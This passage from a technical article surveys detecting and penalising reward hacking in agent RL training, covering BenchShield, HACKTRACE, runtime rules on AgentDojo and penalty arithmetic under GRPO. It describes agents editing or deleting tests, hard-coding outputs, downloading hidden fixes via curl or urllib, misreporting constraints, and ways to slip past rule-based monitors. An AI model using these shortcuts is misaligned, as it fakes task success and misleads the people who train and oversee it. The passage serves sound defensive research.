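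Judges can also be inconsistent. Fu and colleagues altered the evidence without changing the agent's behaviour, for example by compacting the log, removing the agent's reasoning or adding a misleading summary. At least one of four such alterations reversed a model judge's security verdict in 25.4% of cases, and the verdict of a judge with its own tools in 40.9%. Their rules gave the same verdict every time, but consistent rules can still be wrong. After spot checks, the researchers revised 128 of the 956 task-completion rules that a language model had drafted, mostly because the rules were too strict.

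*BenchShield* combines rules with judges. Its rules track events that could affect the reward, such as a file passing from the agent's workspace into the grader. When an event needs interpretation, the system sends a judge only the relevant evidence. The judge's label can flag the run but cannot alter the recorded events. This runtime analysis detected reward hacking with 96% accuracy, compared with 36% for the judge that saw only transcripts. The two systems differ in more than their evidence, so better evidence may not explain the whole gap. *BenchShield* has four possible verdicts, including "Inconclusive", and any detector needs an equivalent for rollouts where a channel it depends on was not fully recorded.

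### What a rule needs to know

Some rules can be checked using only the current event, while others depend on earlier ones. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this difference matters by replaying existing records from three security benchmarks through a standard checker. Runtime verification means checking a sequence of events against a formally stated rule. AgentDojo tests agents against planted text meant to hijack them, STAC contains 483 attacks built from calls that look harmless one at a time, and R-Judge contains agent records labelled safe or unsafe. These benchmarks concern security, not reward hacking, but in both settings some rules depend on earlier events.

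They began with five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky type of action. The rule for destructive actions is

□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a)),

where □ means "at every point in the run", ∀a means "for every action a", and ◆ means "at some earlier point". The five rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks. They also flagged 36 of 123 benign AgentDojo runs, or 29.3%.

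On AgentDojo, the formula worked like a rule about the current call, even though it refers to the past. AgentDojo's user gives only one instruction, at the start, so no approval can occur later and every risky action breaks the rule. Training rollouts on coding tasks usually have a single opening instruction too. The task description therefore has to state any permission that a rule depends on, for instance in a field stating whether the agent may edit the tests.

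Taking history into account changed the results where the records contained it. Kekatos and colleagues compare two banking runs in which the agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one, the payee is a supplier who appears in the past transactions. In the other, the account number appears only in an attacker's email. The two runs can't be told apart from the final call alone. A rule that flagged only transfers to unknown payees reduced false alarms from 11 of 25 benign runs to 6, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

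Other rules depend on how much time has passed, such as one that allows a data export only if the user consented within the last 24 hours. None of the security benchmarks recorded timestamps, so the researchers wrote their own logs to show that such rules work.

| What the judgement needs | Banking and data example | Leap-year example |
|---|---|---|
| Current event | Is this call a transfer? | Is this a write to a test file? |
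| Earlier events | Did a lookup return this payee? | Did the agent write the test file that this test run reads? |
| Elapsed time | Is the consent less than 24 hours old? | Did a source file change within a minute of a download? |
| Meaning | Is the text of this email harmful? | Is the new expected date correct? |

Rules over events cannot answer the questions in the last row. On R-Judge, where most unsafe cases involve content such as misinformation or private information, the general rules flagged only 23.6% of unsafe records, and 16.3% of safe ones. A judge, a person or an independent test has to check whether the new date in the leap-year test is right.

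A rule that relies on history also depends on who could have written that history. The payee rule accepted any payee that appeared in a properly formatted field. Kekatos and colleagues planted one formatted line naming the attacker, and the rule cleared 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. When they accepted only payees returned by a lookup the agent had made, the planted line no longer worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. A coding agent could defeat a similar rule without an outside attacker. If the rule allows any package listed in the project's requirements file, the agent can add a package to the file and then install it. The rule should use the requirements file from the original commit.

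### Whether to label attempts or successes

Engineers need labelled trajectories to train a classifier and to evaluate any detector, so they have to decide what counts as a positive. A task may contain a loophole that the agent never uses, so the label should depend on what the agent did. *BenchShield* describes a record-matching task in which one accepted run used the supplied data and another downloaded the hidden answers. Only the second run should be labelled positive, although the loophole was available in both.

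A harder decision concerns shortcuts that an agent tries without success. In HACKTRACE, Jiang and colleagues label each trajectory τ in two ways:

y_attempt(τ) = A(τ)

y_success(τ) = A(τ) × G(τ).

A is 1 if the final files show test tampering, hard-coded outputs, special treatment of the visible test inputs or another way of bypassing the evaluation. G is 1 if the solution passes the tests available to the agent but fails a hidden test. An agent that deletes one failing test while another still fails has A = 1 and G = 0, so it counts as having attempted to bypass the evaluation but not as having succeeded. The same is true of an agent that tampers with a test and also writes a correct solution.

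Success labels are useful for counting false passing scores, but attempt labels are better for deciding which behaviour to discourage, since a shortcut that fails on one task may work on the next. Gabor and colleagues found that Claude Code sometimes hard-coded answers to only a few test cases and still failed the visible tests, so a team that examined only passing runs would have missed those attempts.

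A label for a whole trajectory also doesn't show when the problem began. *BenchShield* reports that exploits usually emerge partway through a run, after legitimate work. Copying the final label to every step would teach a classifier that reading `src/dates.py` is part of cheating. Pan and colleagues avoid this by marking the first critical error that the agent never corrects and treating everything before it as sound. A language model identifies that step, and in a check on 150 trajectories, 80.0% of its choices were within one step of the human label.

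### The HACKTRACE detection experiment

Jiang and colleagues collected 173,561 trajectories from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on competitive-programming problems. Each trajectory had at most three turns. In one environment the model could rewrite both its solution and the visible tests, and in the other the tests were read-only. The researchers prompted the model to make the tests pass by any means necessary. About 20% of the trajectories in the test set contain a shortcut.

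A GPT-5.4 judge labelled 136,900 trajectories using the problem, the original and final tests, the final files and the results of running them. The remaining 36,661 had failed the visible tests without changing them, so they received a negative label by rule. In a sample of 901 of these, the researchers found five shortcuts. A human annotator who could not see the labels reviewed 305 trajectories, with a language model's help in reading the code, and agreed with 97.0% of the labels. These 305 were chosen to cover every category, so the agreement rate for the whole dataset may differ.

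Filters that seem harmless can hide cheating, as they did in the first version of the labels. The researchers left out trajectories with very short solutions, but many of these trajectories had emptied the test file and submitted no solution. They also left out read-only trajectories that failed the visible tests, and so missed failed attempts to hard-code answers or treat the visible inputs specially. Judging the omitted trajectories added 8,413 positives, about half from each group.

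The main measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen case of cheating a higher score than a randomly chosen case of honest work, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and anything below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank cheating below honest work. Jiang and colleagues calculate AUC separately for each programming problem and average the results, so a detector can't raise its AUC just by identifying the problems where cheating is more common.

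Some detectors read the model's internal states, the numbers a network computes while processing text. On problems with editable tests, these detectors ranked attempted shortcuts with AUCs of 0.13 to 0.65 when trained on successful shortcuts, and 0.96 to 0.998 when trained on all attempts. Much of the difference comes from the labels. Only 294 of the 11,003 attempts in the editable-test training data counted as successes, so training on successes labelled the other 10,709 as acceptable behaviour.

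Most of the successes in the training data came from the read-only environment, which might have explained the poor results on test tampering. The researchers retrained two detectors on editable tests alone, with equal numbers of positives. The detectors still scored 0.94 and 0.99 with attempt labels, but only 0.44 and 0.18 with success labels. Success labels are therefore an unreliable substitute for attempt labels, although the problem was smaller on read-only tests, where some detectors scored about 0.99 with either kind of label.

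Detectors trained or evaluated on attempts also differed in which shortcuts they could find:

| Detector | AUC, editable tests | AUC, read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: the agent edited the test file | 0.920 | 0.500 |
| Classifier: 15 features of the test changes | 0.988 | 0.500 |
| Classifier: those plus 7 features of the solution | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Judge: Qwen3-8B, asked whether the files show a shortcut | 0.672 | 0.995 |
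| Combination: file features and internal states | 0.996 | 0.999 |

The rule and the 15-feature classifier are no better than chance when the agent cannot edit the tests. One of the seven added features is the number of expected outputs that appear literally in the solution, which exposes hard-coding. The small judge, by contrast, recognised hard-coding but often missed changes to the tests.

Across both environments, the classifier using features of the final files alone reached 0.985, and adding internal states raised this to 0.997. The difference matters at a strict threshold. When the researchers allowed false flags on 1% of honest trajectories, the file features caught 74.6% of the shortcuts and the combination caught 99.3%. The combination requires access to the model's internal states, which a trainer normally has. Jiang and colleagues also use internal-state scores as a training penalty.

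These labels describe only the final files, so an agent that edited a test, learned something from the result and restored the file would be labelled honest. The model had no shell and returned complete files each turn, so the dataset contains no package installations, network connections or background processes. High AUCs on this dataset therefore don't show that a detector would recognise a downloaded fix in a long rollout with tools.

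### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 2% of 10,000 rollouts involve reward hacking, and a detector flags 90% of those rollouts (its recall) and 5% of the legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Legitimate | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Of the 670 flags, 180 are correct, a precision of 27%. Precision is this low because legitimate rollouts outnumber hacks 49 to 1.

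If the trainer subtracts a penalty for every flag, it punishes 490 legitimate rollouts along with 180 hacks. If the 490 have something in common, such as installing a dependency, the agent may learn to avoid it. False flags do less harm if the trainer filters out flagged rollouts instead. Removing all 670 reduces the share of hacks from 2% to about 0.2% and discards 5% of the legitimate data, which may be a good trade if the false flags are scattered. If they are concentrated in one kind of task, the filter removes much of that task from the training data. For human review, the detector reduces the number of rollouts to read from 10,000 to 670, of which about one in four are hacks. Reviewers who read only flagged rollouts will miss the other 20 hacks.

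Reducing false flags improves precision much more than catching the remaining hacks. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 29%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would raise it to 65%. A second detector with the same error rates, applied only to flagged rollouts, would leave 162 hacks and about 25 false flags, for a precision of 87%. This assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent. If both wrongly flag dependency installation as cheating, the second check removes few of those false flags.

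Precision also depends on how common hacking is. At its 1% threshold, HACKTRACE's combined detector would have a precision of about 96% on its test set, where a fifth of the trajectories are positive. With the same error rates and 2% hacking, the precision would be 67%. Precision would also fall during a training run that made hacks rarer, even if the detector's error rates stayed the same.

A team therefore needs a good estimate of a detector's false-positive rate before attaching a penalty to it, and a small sample cannot provide one. Even if a detector raises no false flags in 300 legitimate rollouts, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. The 29.3% rate from the AgentDojo study has a 95% confidence interval of 22.0 to 37.8%. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that their general rules are suitable for choosing runs for human review, not for blocking actions.

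### Legitimate behaviour that resembles a violation

Installing a dependency can start several programs, open network connections and write files outside the repository. Downloading the published fix for the bug an agent is supposed to repair can produce the same types of event. A rule that flags every outbound connection would flag both, so a useful rule has to depend on the destination, the package and the project's original requirements. Even an ordinary package index can give the agent the fix if it installs a later release of the project it is working on.

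How often rules flag benign runs depends on the kind of task. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where users regularly ask the agent to move money, the five general rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of benign runs. In the travel tasks, the figures were 16.5% and 11.1%. A dependency rule could likewise flag many benign runs in a training set where many projects need extra packages. Engineers should therefore measure the false-positive rate for each kind of task rather than rely on an average over all tasks.

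Changes to test files can be innocent too. Gabor and colleagues found six cases in which Google's Gemini CLI solved the task correctly but deleted the test script. They suggest that the model had learned in training to clean up its own temporary files, and they classify the deletions as undesirable but not as reward hacking. A rule based only on the current event would flag all six. A rule that also used the history could check whether the file existed at the start and whether any test run followed the deletion.

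Sometimes the task is faulty. In nine of Gabor and colleagues' problems, the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers on four of them, compared with one of the other 145. Hard-coding is still a shortcut, but on some of these problems a genuine solution had almost no chance of passing. When flags cluster on one task, engineers should check its tests before they penalise the agent.

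Comparing rollouts on the same task can help show whether an action is suspicious. If all eight rollouts in a group install the same package, the task probably needs it. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) applies this idea by prompting a judge to find the outliers among several trajectories. The method is weakest when a shortcut is already common. In the leap-year group, three of the five passing rollouts edited the test, so a judge looking for unusual behaviour might flag the two that did not.

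## Using the record to change the reward

When a detector finds agents taking a shortcut, engineers can lower the reward for those rollouts or change the environment so that the shortcut no longer works. They should usually consider changing the environment first, because the shortcut then earns nothing. The trainer doesn't need to detect it accurately, and the agent gains nothing by hiding it.

### Closing a loophole before penalising its use

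In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took this approach with a coding agent built on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They trained it on about 6,000 tasks from SWE-smith, a dataset made by inserting bugs into real Python projects. The public copy of a project doesn't contain the inserted bug, so an agent that obtains this copy has the answer. The agents obtained the public code by searching the Git history for the correct commit, downloading source code from GitHub with `wget` or `curl`, fetching a package's source with `pip`, and using Python networking libraries such as `urllib`. The researchers recorded rollouts together with container logs, and used AI agents to search these records for such problems.

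They then disabled Git commands, hid the `.git` directory and blocked outbound connections except to listed services. A detector looking for `curl` commands would have missed the downloads made through `urllib`, whereas a network policy applies to every program in the sandbox. The trained model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, rose from 41.8% to 56.4%. He and colleagues compare training settings that differ only in how they compute the update, so we can't tell how much the restrictions contributed to the gain.

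HACKTRACE gives a rough idea of how much blocking a shortcut can achieve. Jiang and colleagues repeated their data collection with prompts that did not invite shortcuts. When the model could edit the tests, 19.5% of 3,040 trajectories still took a shortcut, nearly always by editing them. When the tests were read-only, only 0.9% of 4,000 trajectories did, by hard-coding outputs or writing special cases for the visible inputs. The comparison is approximate because the two collections used different programming problems. Both rates also describe the model before reinforcement learning, and training could make hard-coding more common if it is the only shortcut that still earns reward.

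Blocking can interfere with legitimate work. Developers use the Git history to find out why a line changed, and many projects need packages from the internet. Amazon's tests of reference patches showed that blocking outbound traffic can also change the verdict on a correct patch. An agent that trains without Git gets no practice in using it, which matters if it will have Git once deployed.

Penalties are therefore most useful when engineers can't block a shortcut without also blocking legitimate actions. Some tasks require the agent to change the tests, for example, and file permissions can't stop it from hard-coding answers in a solution it is supposed to write. Engineers can also block a shortcut and penalise attempts to use it, since a blocked download still leaves a denied connection in the record.

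### Judges that score the whole trajectory

A reward model or judge can reward good work as well as penalize bad work. *OneSearch-VL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to answer questions about images and videos by inspecting them and searching the web. Two judge calls score each complete trajectory. One checks whether the tool results establish the facts the answer needs and whether the agent's reasoning follows from those results. The other checks whether the agent identified the right objects or video frames and used them in its searches. For each question, the judges receive a rubric with the required facts, their supporting sources and the relevant parts of the image or video.

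The total reward is

R = R_format × (λ₁R_answer + λ₂R_query + λ₃R_judge),

where R_format checks that the output has a valid structure, R_answer scores the final answer, R_query scores the search queries and R_judge combines the two judge scores. The researchers added these terms one at a time and measured average accuracy over six benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 55.8 |
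| RL with the answer reward | 56.3 |
| … plus query quality | 57.3 |
| … plus query quality and evidence | 59.0 |
| … plus query quality and visual grounding | 59.3 |
| … plus all three | 61.1 |

Rewarding only the answer gained half a point. Adding the judges to the answer and query rewards gained 3.8 points, and because the benchmarks score final answers, this gain reflects more than higher scores from the judges. The rubric probably helps, because it lets these judges compare the trajectory with known facts. The *BenchShield* judge that did worse than chance had only the task, the transcript and the outcome. However, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the software pipeline that builds the rubrics may introduce errors and that the judges may be biased.

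The formula adds the terms together, so a trajectory can earn credit for its evidence even if its answer is wrong, or for a correct answer without evidence. Partial credit helps the agent learn from difficult questions. To stop unsupported answers from earning a reward, the trainer has to multiply the terms instead or give the judge a veto.

Code can perform many of these checks without a judge. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam et al., 2026) describes a system at Uber that computes rewards from the logged events of simulated customer-support agents. The system compares the final state with a known correct one, counts database records before and after the run to find any the agent shouldn't have created, and checks the agent's factual claims against the tools' responses. Someone training a coding agent could use the last method to check the agent's claim that all tests pass against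 the recorded exit status of the test run. The Uber team found that when rewards were based only on the outcome, agents had misrepresented constraints in about 40% of the episodes that training reinforced. The paper doesn't report the number of episodes or any results from training with the added checks.

The same system penalises redundant calls, defined as repeats of a successful call with identical parameters. This definition would work badly for coding tasks, because an agent should rerun the same `pytest` command after changing the code. A better rule would count the repeat as redundant only if no file had changed since the previous run, which can be checked if the record includes file writes.

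### How large a penalty has to be

In its simplest form, a penalised reward is

R − λψ,

where R is the outcome reward, ψ is the detector's score from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The leap-year group contains two honest passes, three passes by shortcut and three honest failures. If the detector is perfect, ψ is 1 for the shortcuts and 0 for the rest, so their rewards are 1, 1 − λ and 0. GRPO then gives the following advantages.

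| Kind of rollout | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pass | +0.77 | +1.44 | +1.73 | +1.44 | +0.90 |
| Pass by shortcut | +0.77 | +0.16 | −0.58 | −1.12 | −1.29 |
| Honest failure | −1.29 | −1.12 | −0.58 | +0.16 | +0.68 |

At λ = 0.5, the update still reinforces shortcuts, even though the detector catches every one. A shortcut's advantage is negative only when its reward is below the group's mean. With h honest passes, s shortcuts and f honest failures, this means

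1 − λ < (h + s(1 − λ)) / (h + s + f),

which simplifies to λ > f / (h + f). The right-hand side is the share of honest attempts that fail, here 3/5, so λ has to exceed 0.6. The harder the task, the larger the penalty has to be.

A detected shortcut ranks below an honest failure only if λ > 1, because the shortcut earns 1 − λ and the failure earns 0. At λ = 1 the two rewards are equal, so the update treats the shortcut and the failure alike.

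The difference matters most when no honest attempt passes. Suppose one rollout takes the shortcut and seven fail honestly. For any penalty λ below 1, the shortcut's reward is (7/8)(1 − λ) above the mean, and the standard deviation is (√7/8)(1 − λ). Dividing the first by the second cancels (1 − λ) and leaves an advantage of √7, or +2.65. Cutting the shortcut's reward from 1 to 0.1 therefore has no effect on this group's advantages. At λ = 1, all the rewards are equal and the group contributes no gradient. Above 1, the shortcut's advantage is −2.65 and each honest failure gets +0.38.

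A real detector rarely gives scores of exactly 0 and 1. If a shortcut scores ψ_s and an honest failure scores ψ_f, the shortcut ranks lower only when

λ > 1 / (ψ_s − ψ_f).

λ has to exceed 1.25 when the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and 2 when they are 0.6 and 0.1. A larger weight can therefore offset the reward for shortcuts with lower detector scores, but it also increases the penalty on honest work with small scores. At λ = 10, an honest pass that scores 0.15 gets a reward of −0.5 and ranks below an honest failure that scores 0.

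False flags can harm training even at moderate weights. If the detector wrongly flags one of the two honest passes in the leap-year group at λ = 2, that rollout's advantage changes from +1.44 to −0.90, while each of the three honest failures gets +0.54. The update then makes a correct repair less likely and the three failed attempts more likely.

Even with a perfect detector, penalising shortcuts at λ = 2 raises the advantage of honest failures to +0.16. This may do no harm in the example, where those attempts addressed the actual bug, but an agent that gives up without changing any code gets the same advantage. The problem grows with λ. At λ = 10, an honest pass is only 0.22 ahead of an honest failure, compared with 1.28 at λ = 2, so the agent learns little about solving the task from groups that contain shortcuts. Screening out flagged rollouts instead of penalising them avoids reinforcing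 failures in this way.

### The HACKTRACE training experiment

Jiang and colleagues tested this formula by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 120 steps. At each step, the model attempted one of 200 programming problems eight times, with up to three turns per attempt. R was 1 if the solution passed the visible tests, and ψ came from a detector that read the model's internal states while the model wrote code. Every 20 steps, they evaluated the model on 60 other problems, and a GPT-5.4 judge classified the passing solutions as honest or not.

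There were two training settings, called "correct" and "mixed". The table shows the share of passing solutions that cheated and the share of all attempts that passed without cheating, averaged over the evaluations.

| λ | Setting | Cheating among passes, no penalty → penalty | Honest passes among attempts, no penalty → penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | mixed | 81.6% → 81.3% | 8.2% → 9.5% |
| 1 | mixed | 81.6% → 29.8% | 8.2% → 23.1% |
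| 2 | correct | 85.1% → 2.4% | 8.3% → 28.7% |
| 10 | correct | 85.1% → 4.7% | 8.3% → 28.7% |
| 10 | mixed | 81.6% → 2.7% | 8.2% → 27.4% |

In another setting, with a much weaker pull towards the original model, 91.3% of passes involved cheating when there was no penalty, compared with 2.8% with the penalty at λ = 10.

The results broadly match the arithmetic. In the part of the HACKTRACE dataset with editable tests, about four in five honest attempts fail. If the training problems were similar, λ would have to exceed roughly 0.8 for training to discourage shortcuts in the average group. A weight of 0.5 is too small, and a weight of 1 works only in groups with some honest passes. The experiment tested 0.5 and 1 in a different setting from 2, so the table is not a clean comparison of weights, but the results at 10 are similar in both settings.

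A more accurate detector did not make the smaller penalty weights safe. The researchers also trained with a self-report probe, which asks the model whether it responded truthfully, supplies the answer "Yes", and reads the resulting internal states. The probe was slightly more accurate than HACKTRACE's detector on the original dataset. At λ = 0.5, the cheating rate was 52.5% with the probe and 81.3% with HACKTRACE's detector. At λ = 1, HACKTRACE's detector had the lower rate, 29.8% compared with 38.8%.

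Stronger penalties also increased the share of honest solutions. At λ = 2 and 10, across the versions of HACKTRACE's detector, 27 to 32% of attempts passed the visible tests honestly, compared with 5 to 8% without a penalty. But only 16 to 17% of attempts did so and also passed the hidden tests, compared with 3 to 6% without a penalty. So nearly half of the honest passes were wrong in ways that the visible tests missed and the penalty did not address.

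Longer training changed the result at λ = 1. Between steps 260 and 360, the HACKTRACE policies no longer cheated and passed honestly on 21.3% of attempts, while 50.9% of passes with the self-report probe still involved cheating. At λ = 0.5, HACKTRACE's penalty remained worse than the probe's. At λ = 10, a later version of HACKTRACE's detector held cheating to 0.8%, with honest passes on 19.9% of attempts. Honest passes had averaged 30.8% with the same version over the first 120 steps, so honest performance may have declined with further training. A weight that fails at step 120 can evidently succeed later, but this isn't guaranteed, since the probe's penalty at the same weight didn't recover.

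Most of these results concern internal states, which a trajectory record of tool calls and system events does not contain. The closest result for such a record comes from a penalty based on 22 features of the final code and tests. The penalty reduced cheating to 1.2%, and after 240 steps its detector still separated the model's shortcuts from its honest work with an AUC of 0.98. A penalty based on only the seven features that describe the solution left cheating at 10.5% after 120 steps. A detector needs a separate test of whether it keeps working as the model adapts to its penalty.

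### Penalties by severity

Some violations deserve larger penalties than others. *ADR-0024*, a design record for Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, describes software that checks an agent's actions against written policies during training and subtracts a penalty for each violation. The software logs every violation, including minor ones, and records the policy, a description, the severity (one of four levels), the step, the time and whether it blocked the action. A critical violation ends the episode immediately so that the agent can't take further unsafe actions.

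Microsoft's *Tutorial 15 — RL Training Governance* gives the default reward values. A critical violation subtracts 100, a high one 50, a medium one 10 and a low one 1. A run without violations receives a bonus of 5, and the total must stay between −100 and 100. Unless engineers supply another reward, the task itself contributes only 1 for success and 0 for failure.

These defaults can make task success almost irrelevant to the reward. A failure with no violations earns 5, while a success with one low-severity violation earns 0. If the three shortcuts in the leap-year group count as high-severity violations, the honest passes earn 6, the honest failures 5 and the shortcuts −49. The advantages are then +0.80, +0.76 and −1.29, so the update reinforces honest failures almost as strongly as honest passes. Microsoft makes the values configurable, and engineers should scale them to their own task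 reward before using them.

The limits on the total can also remove distinctions between severity levels. The tutorial suggests a "conservative" setting for early training, with penalties of 200 for critical violations and 100 for high ones. Unless engineers change the default floor of −100, a successful run with a critical violation earns −100 and one with a high violation earns −99. Further violations in either run lower the reward by at most one point.

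An optional multiplicative mode halves the task reward after a violation of any severity. Without the clean-run bonus, a successful shortcut gets 0.5 and an honest failure gets 0, the same as at λ = 0.5. In a group with no honest passes, the shortcut would still receive the full +2.65. The mode also has no effect on an attempted shortcut that fails, because its task reward is already 0.

A separate component, for environments that give a reward at every step, uses a base penalty of 10. It multiplies this by ten for critical violations and by five for high-severity ones, but treats medium and low violations alike. A successful step with no violations earns a bonus of 10. With the default task reward of 1 and the step cost of 0.1, each such step earns 10.9. Ten of them earn 109, which is more than the penalty of 100 for a critical violation. An agent might therefore learn to prolong an episode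 with harmless actions.

When the task reward is 0 or 1, it is easier to choose penalties by deciding how the outcomes should rank. With a penalty below 1, a successful rollout that contains a violation still scores higher than an honest failure, which may suit minor violations such as leaving temporary files behind. It scores lower if the penalty is above 1. As described earlier, small penalties discourage a violation only when enough clean rollouts in the group succeed.

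### Rewards for individual steps

A penalty on a whole rollout also falls on the turns in which the agent did honest work. Step-level rewards score each turn separately.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, used them to train a model to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. In each training trajectory, the model had four turns to write a kernel and improve it, with feedback from running the previous version. An incorrect kernel scored 0. A correct one scored 0.3 plus its speedup, the running time of a standard implementation divided by that of the kernel. The reward for turn t was

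R_t = Σ γ^(i−t) S_i,

where S_i is the score on turn i, the sum runs from turn t to the last turn T, and γ = 0.4 reduces the weight of later scores.

Suppose the first kernel is incorrect, the second is correct at half the standard speed, and the third is correct at one and a half times the standard speed. Their scores are 0, 0.8 and 1.8. The third turn earns 1.8, the second earns 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.8 = 1.52, and the first earns 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 1.8 = 0.61. The incorrect first attempt gets some credit because it led to better ones. GRPO then compares all 64 turns from 16 trajectories on the same task.

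The researchers compared this model with its base model, QwQ-32B, and with a model trained to write a kernel in a single turn. On 100 new tasks, each model made 16 attempts of eight turns.

| Model | Tasks with a correct kernel | Average speedup, best of 16 attempts | Average speedup per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56% | 0.53× | 0.08× |
| Single-turn training | 82% | 0.85× | 0.35× |
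| Multi-turn training | 82% | 1.10× | 0.40× |

The model trained over multiple turns wrote faster kernels but did not solve more tasks. It also practised responding to feedback, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the step-level reward. A second experiment changed only the reward, comparing the sum of later scores with the best later score, each at γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.8. The sum with γ = 0.4 did worst on the first turn but improved most over eight turns. The best later score with γ = 0.8 did better with fewer turns.

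Baronio and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for kernels that merely compiled or ran. The model then produced kernels that compiled but gave wrong results. Any reward for an intermediate step carries this risk, because the agent can learn to complete the step without making progress on the task.

Kernel writing suits step-level rewards because the trainer can run and score the result of every turn. On a repository task, most turns search or read files and have no obvious score, but the trainer can still use a trajectory record to penalize the right turn. In the example record, the parent links connect the edited test to the model call that ran `check.sh`. If that turn receives a penalty of 2 and γ = 0.4, the previous turn loses 0.8 and the one before it loses 0.32. Later turns are not penalized, so a correct repair made after the edit keeps its credit.

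The same γ would work badly for the final outcome of a long rollout. With γ = 0.4, a reward of 1 for passing the tests contributes only about 0.0001 to a turn ten turns earlier, and the rollouts in the OpenHands run averaged 83 turns. A trainer could use a γ much closer to 1, or give the outcome reward to every turn and use the step-level calculation only for penalties.

A rollout can also split into several training samples without any step-level reward, for example when the harness summarises the conversation or starts a subagent. In He and colleagues' coding runs, a rollout produced 2.4 samples on average, and only 36% of rollouts did not split. If the trainer calculates the group's mean over samples, longer rollouts count more than once. If one rollout has reward 1 and three samples, and another has reward 0 and one sample, the mean is 0.75 instead of 0.5. A penalised rollout that split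 into many samples would lower the mean and raise the other rollouts' advantages.

He and colleagues therefore argue for calculating advantages over whole rollouts. In their experiment, this change alone reduced the validation reward from 35.0% to 33.1%. When they also stopped rollouts with more text from having more influence on the update, the reward rose to 38.2%.

### Rewarding tool use itself

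Engineers sometimes want to reward how an agent uses its tools, for example to encourage thorough searches or discourage wasteful ones. In *CodeGrep*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried three versions of such a reward. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to search a repository and list the files relevant to an issue. A separate coding agent, which they did not train, received the list and tried to fix the issue. The search model could make up to eight tool calls per turn for three turns before answering.

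Versions 1 and 2 scored the answer by averaging the accuracy of the files with the accuracy of the line ranges it gave. The researchers also calculated c, the average number of tool calls per turn. Version 1 reduced the reward when c exceeded 4:

reward = score / max(1, c/4).

This can reverse the ranking of two rollouts. An answer that scores 0.8 after eight calls per turn gets a reward of 0.4, less than an answer that scores 0.5 after four calls per turn.

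Version 2 removed this discount and gave rollouts with no tool calls a reward of zero. GRPO calculated the advantages as usual, and the trainer then multiplied each one by

√min(c/4, 1).

A rollout with one call per turn therefore received half its normal advantage. The sign of the advantage stayed the same, so good answers still ranked above bad ones. This scaling weakens the update for every rollout with few calls, including those that training should discourage, and does not directly reward tool use.

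Version 3 kept the scaling but scored only the files. The coding agent never used the line ranges, and many training labels had none, so the model had been losing reward for answers that nobody could check.

| Version | Drift from the original model | Turns per search | Issues resolved | Tokens per resolved issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search model | – | – | 25.8% | 631,000 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 3.8 | 27.0% | 627,000 |
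| 2 | 0.09 | 2.9 | 26.6% | 584,000 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 2.3 | 27.0% | 514,000 |

The drift column gives the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original's. Chen and colleagues conclude that an efficiency signal is more stable when the trainer applies it to the advantage rather than the reward. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because the two versions differ in what they encourage as well as in where the trainer applies the signal. Version 1 discounts rollouts with many calls, while version 2 discounts those with few.

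In version 2, the model's outputs also grew to about 2,000 tokens midway through training, a new problem. Most of the improvement in efficiency came with version 3, which changed the task score and left the tool-use signal unchanged. The coding agent used 15% fewer tokens with version 3 than without a search model on the 96 issues it resolved in both settings. The gain in resolved issues was only six out of 500.

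The number of calls an agent makes is a weak measure of their usefulness, and an agent can raise its average call count by adding pointless searches. Rewarding what the agent found, as the evidence judge in OneSearch-VL does, is a safer way to encourage thorough investigation.

### What potential-based shaping can and cannot do

Adding rewards for intermediate progress, called reward shaping, can speed up learning, but it can also change which behaviour earns the most reward. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) discusses an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. It earned a reward for moving towards the goal but lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

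They showed how to avoid this. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that expresses how promising each state s is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the task's discount factor. The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and loses when it moves back, so riding in circles no longer pays. Ng and colleagues proved that this extra reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that any other form of shaping reward can change them in some environments.

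The proof relies on terms cancelling. Over a trajectory that visits states s₀ to s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials between the first and last states are each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. If the final state's potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the agent's actions cannot change.

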